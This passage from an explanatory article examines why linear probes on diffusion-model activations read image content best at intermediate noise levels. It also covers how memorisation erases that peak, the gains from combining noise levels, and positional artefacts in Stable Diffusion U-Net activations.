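Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the picture, so $\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha$. At $\sigma = 0.14$, $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.98, so the "intermediate" noise level that works best is still much closer to the finished image than to pure noise.

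The explanation starts with a simplified model of pictures. Each of $K$ categories has its own small set of directions, and a picture from category $k$ is

$$x_0 = U_k\,a + \delta\,\tilde U_k\,e$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the directions for category $k$, those of $\tilde U_k$ are the directions for all the other categories, and $a$ and $e$ are random numbers with variance 1. The second term is smaller because $\delta$ is less than 1, and it represents details that don't help identify the category, such as the background. With one direction each for dogs, cars and ships, a dog picture might be $(1.1, 0.2, -0.1)$.

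Li and colleagues derive the best possible denoiser for such pictures. As noise increases, two things happen:

1. The denoiser removes irrelevant details faster than it removes the category. If it knows the category, it multiplies the main part by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the details by $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\delta = \sigma = 0.2$, it keeps 96% of the main part but only 50% of the details, which makes the category easier to read.
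2. The denoiser becomes less certain of the category. It gives each category a weight, and the weights sum to 1. When the noise is very strong they are nearly equal, so its estimate mixes dogs, cars and ships.

The first effect dominates at low noise and the second at high noise. Li and colleagues combine them in an approximate signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the part of the denoiser's estimate that lies in the correct category's directions with the rest:

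$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{C_t}{K-1}\left(\frac{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^+)}{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^-)}\right)^2, \qquad h(w) = (1-\delta^2)\,w+\delta^2$$

Here $w^+$ is the average weight on the correct category, $w^-$ is the average weight on each wrong one, and $C_t$ falls with noise but hardly affects the shape of the curve. For three categories with $\delta = 0.2$, and with weights chosen for illustration, the squared term behaves like this:

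| $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ | $w^+$ | $w^-$ | Squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Yang and Wang had offered a simpler argument based on a linear network. At high noise, the input is almost entirely noise, so a network that predicts the noise can do well by copying its input and gains little from representing the picture. That helps explain why accuracy falls at high noise, but not why it rises at first.

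Accuracy falls partly because the network processes the picture differently at different timesteps, not only because noise hides the picture. When Li and colleagues gave the network a clean picture and changed only the timestep it received, accuracy still peaked at an intermediate timestep.

The theory may also explain why dog breeds are easiest to read at a lower noise level than everyday objects are. The shape of an ear is irrelevant to the label "dog" but not to the label "beagle". On this account, the best noise level depends on which details matter for the labels, so it can differ between questions even when the activations are the same. In a simulation with well-separated categories, the peak disappeared, and accuracy fell steadily from 100% at the lowest noise to 53% at the highest.

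The theory describes an ideal denoiser with a single layer of features, so it doesn't cover depth. If the theory is right, any accurate denoiser could show the peak, whether it represents pictures compactly or across many layers.

### How memorisation removes the peak

A diffusion model with too few training pictures eventually memorises and reproduces them instead of making new ones. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 pictures from CIFAR-10. With enough pictures, probing accuracy had its usual peak at an intermediate noise level, but with few, it was highest at the lowest noise level and fell as noise increased.

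The same change happened during training. With 4,096 pictures, the peak was clear until the model had processed about 7.5 million training examples, counting repeats. As training continued, a steady decline replaced the peak, and the model's outputs increasingly copied the training set. Experiments on pets and TinyImageNet gave the same pattern.

Developers could therefore use the shape of the curve to tell when a model is starting to memorise. They would only need to read content out of the layers and measure how accuracy changes with noise, without knowing which activations the model uses to generate images.

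### Combining several noise levels

If one timestep held all the readable content, adding others shouldn't help. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier at the best noise level and at two levels on either side, then averaged the five classifiers' scores. They tested DiT and EDM, a diffusion model that works on 64×64 pixels, using a selection of ImageNet categories. To make the task harder, they also gave wrong labels to 80% of the training pictures:

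| Model | Training labels | Best single level | Five levels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | All correct | 67.2% | 72.0% |
| EDM | 80% wrong | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| DiT | All correct | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| DiT | 80% wrong | 47.3% | 56.3% |

Combining noise levels always helped, which suggests that they carry partly different information, but averaging classifiers can help even when they all have access to the same information. If five classifiers each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. This effect could account for most of the large gains with wrong labels. Training five classifiers at one noise level, each with different random noise, would show how much of the gain depends on using several levels.

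Even a real gain would be weak evidence for a distributed representation, because with correct labels DiT's best single level already gives almost the full accuracy.

However, training on several noise levels improves the features at a single level. A CIFAR-10 denoiser trained only at $\sigma = 0.002$ gave a probing accuracy of 32.3%, and adding two higher noise levels to its training raised this to 58.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shared weights, through which learning at one noise level improves the features at others.

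### Whether the best layer is a compact representation

Even if a dog's breed can be read from a layer, that layer may contain very little else about the picture. Choosing among 37 breeds takes only about 5 bits of information, whereas Stable Diffusion's compressed version of a 512×512 picture has 16,384 numbers. A perfect breed classifier would leave the dog's position, its surroundings and the lighting unknown. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer contains enough information to determine the whole picture.

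Using photographs also makes this a test of recognition, because the breed is already in the picture before the denoiser runs. During generation, the model has to determine the breed while the image is still mostly noise. In *Revelio*, breeds were easiest to read at timestep 25. When Schaerf and colleagues swapped skip connections in Stable Diffusion, the last 150 timesteps, which include timestep 25, only refined the picture, so the breed probably can no longer be changed when it is easiest to read.

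The best noise level for reading content also differs from the best one for image quality. In the preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues compared the denoiser's clean-image estimates at different noise levels. The category was easiest to identify from the estimates at an intermediate level, but the estimates looked most like real pictures at the lowest level, where all the details irrelevant to the category remain. A model needs those details to produce good images, so a layer that has discarded them may be ideal for a classifier but can't supply everything the picture needs.

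Decoding information from a layer doesn't establish that the model uses it. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a study of models that plan a car's path, makes the same point. Probes can still help to find layers that matter if researchers then intervene, as Zaleska and colleagues did when they steered the layers they had picked out with probes. In a similar test for breeds, researchers would take the direction that separates two breeds, add it to decoder block 1 at several noise levels, and check at which levels the dog changes.

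### Position signals and other artefacts

Activations also contain patterns that have little to do with what the picture shows. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) examined three versions of Stable Diffusion using 500 ImageNet photographs, an empty prompt and timestep 50.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear probe could predict the row and column of a grid position from its activations alone. It was over 90% accurate in the layers around the bottleneck, including the first two decoder blocks. Activations at the same position in different photographs were also unusually similar, especially after the first decoder block.

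Position information in the activations can mislead any method that matches parts of two pictures by comparing activations. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a content part and a position part, where all parts are equally long and any two different parts are at right angles. An eye and a wheel at the same position then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but so do two eyes at different positions. The similarity score alone can't show whether the content or the position matches.

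Position can inflate the results of a probe that predicts layout. If the sky is usually at the top of the training photographs, a probe can label the top rows "sky" without using any information about the picture. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with one that receives only the row and column.

Corners cause a separate problem, because their activations are often similar whatever the image shows there. To rule out similar content as the cause, Loos and Linhardt processed each photograph twice, once whole and once cropped, and compared the same regions. The regions were more alike when they lay in the corners of the input.

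They also found small patches, typically 2×2 grid positions, with unusually large activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, about a quarter of the photographs had at least one such patch. For a given photograph, the patches stayed in the same place across layers but moved when the timestep or the model changed, so they don't simply mark an important object. The patches occur in decoder block 1, where *Revelio* reports the highest accuracies, and could distort any average over the grid, including the input to a sparse autoencoder.

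Loos and Linhardt suggest that these patches might store information about the whole picture, as some tokens do in image classifiers. If so, they would not be purely artefacts. Replacing the patches with ordinary activations during generation would show whether the picture depends on them.
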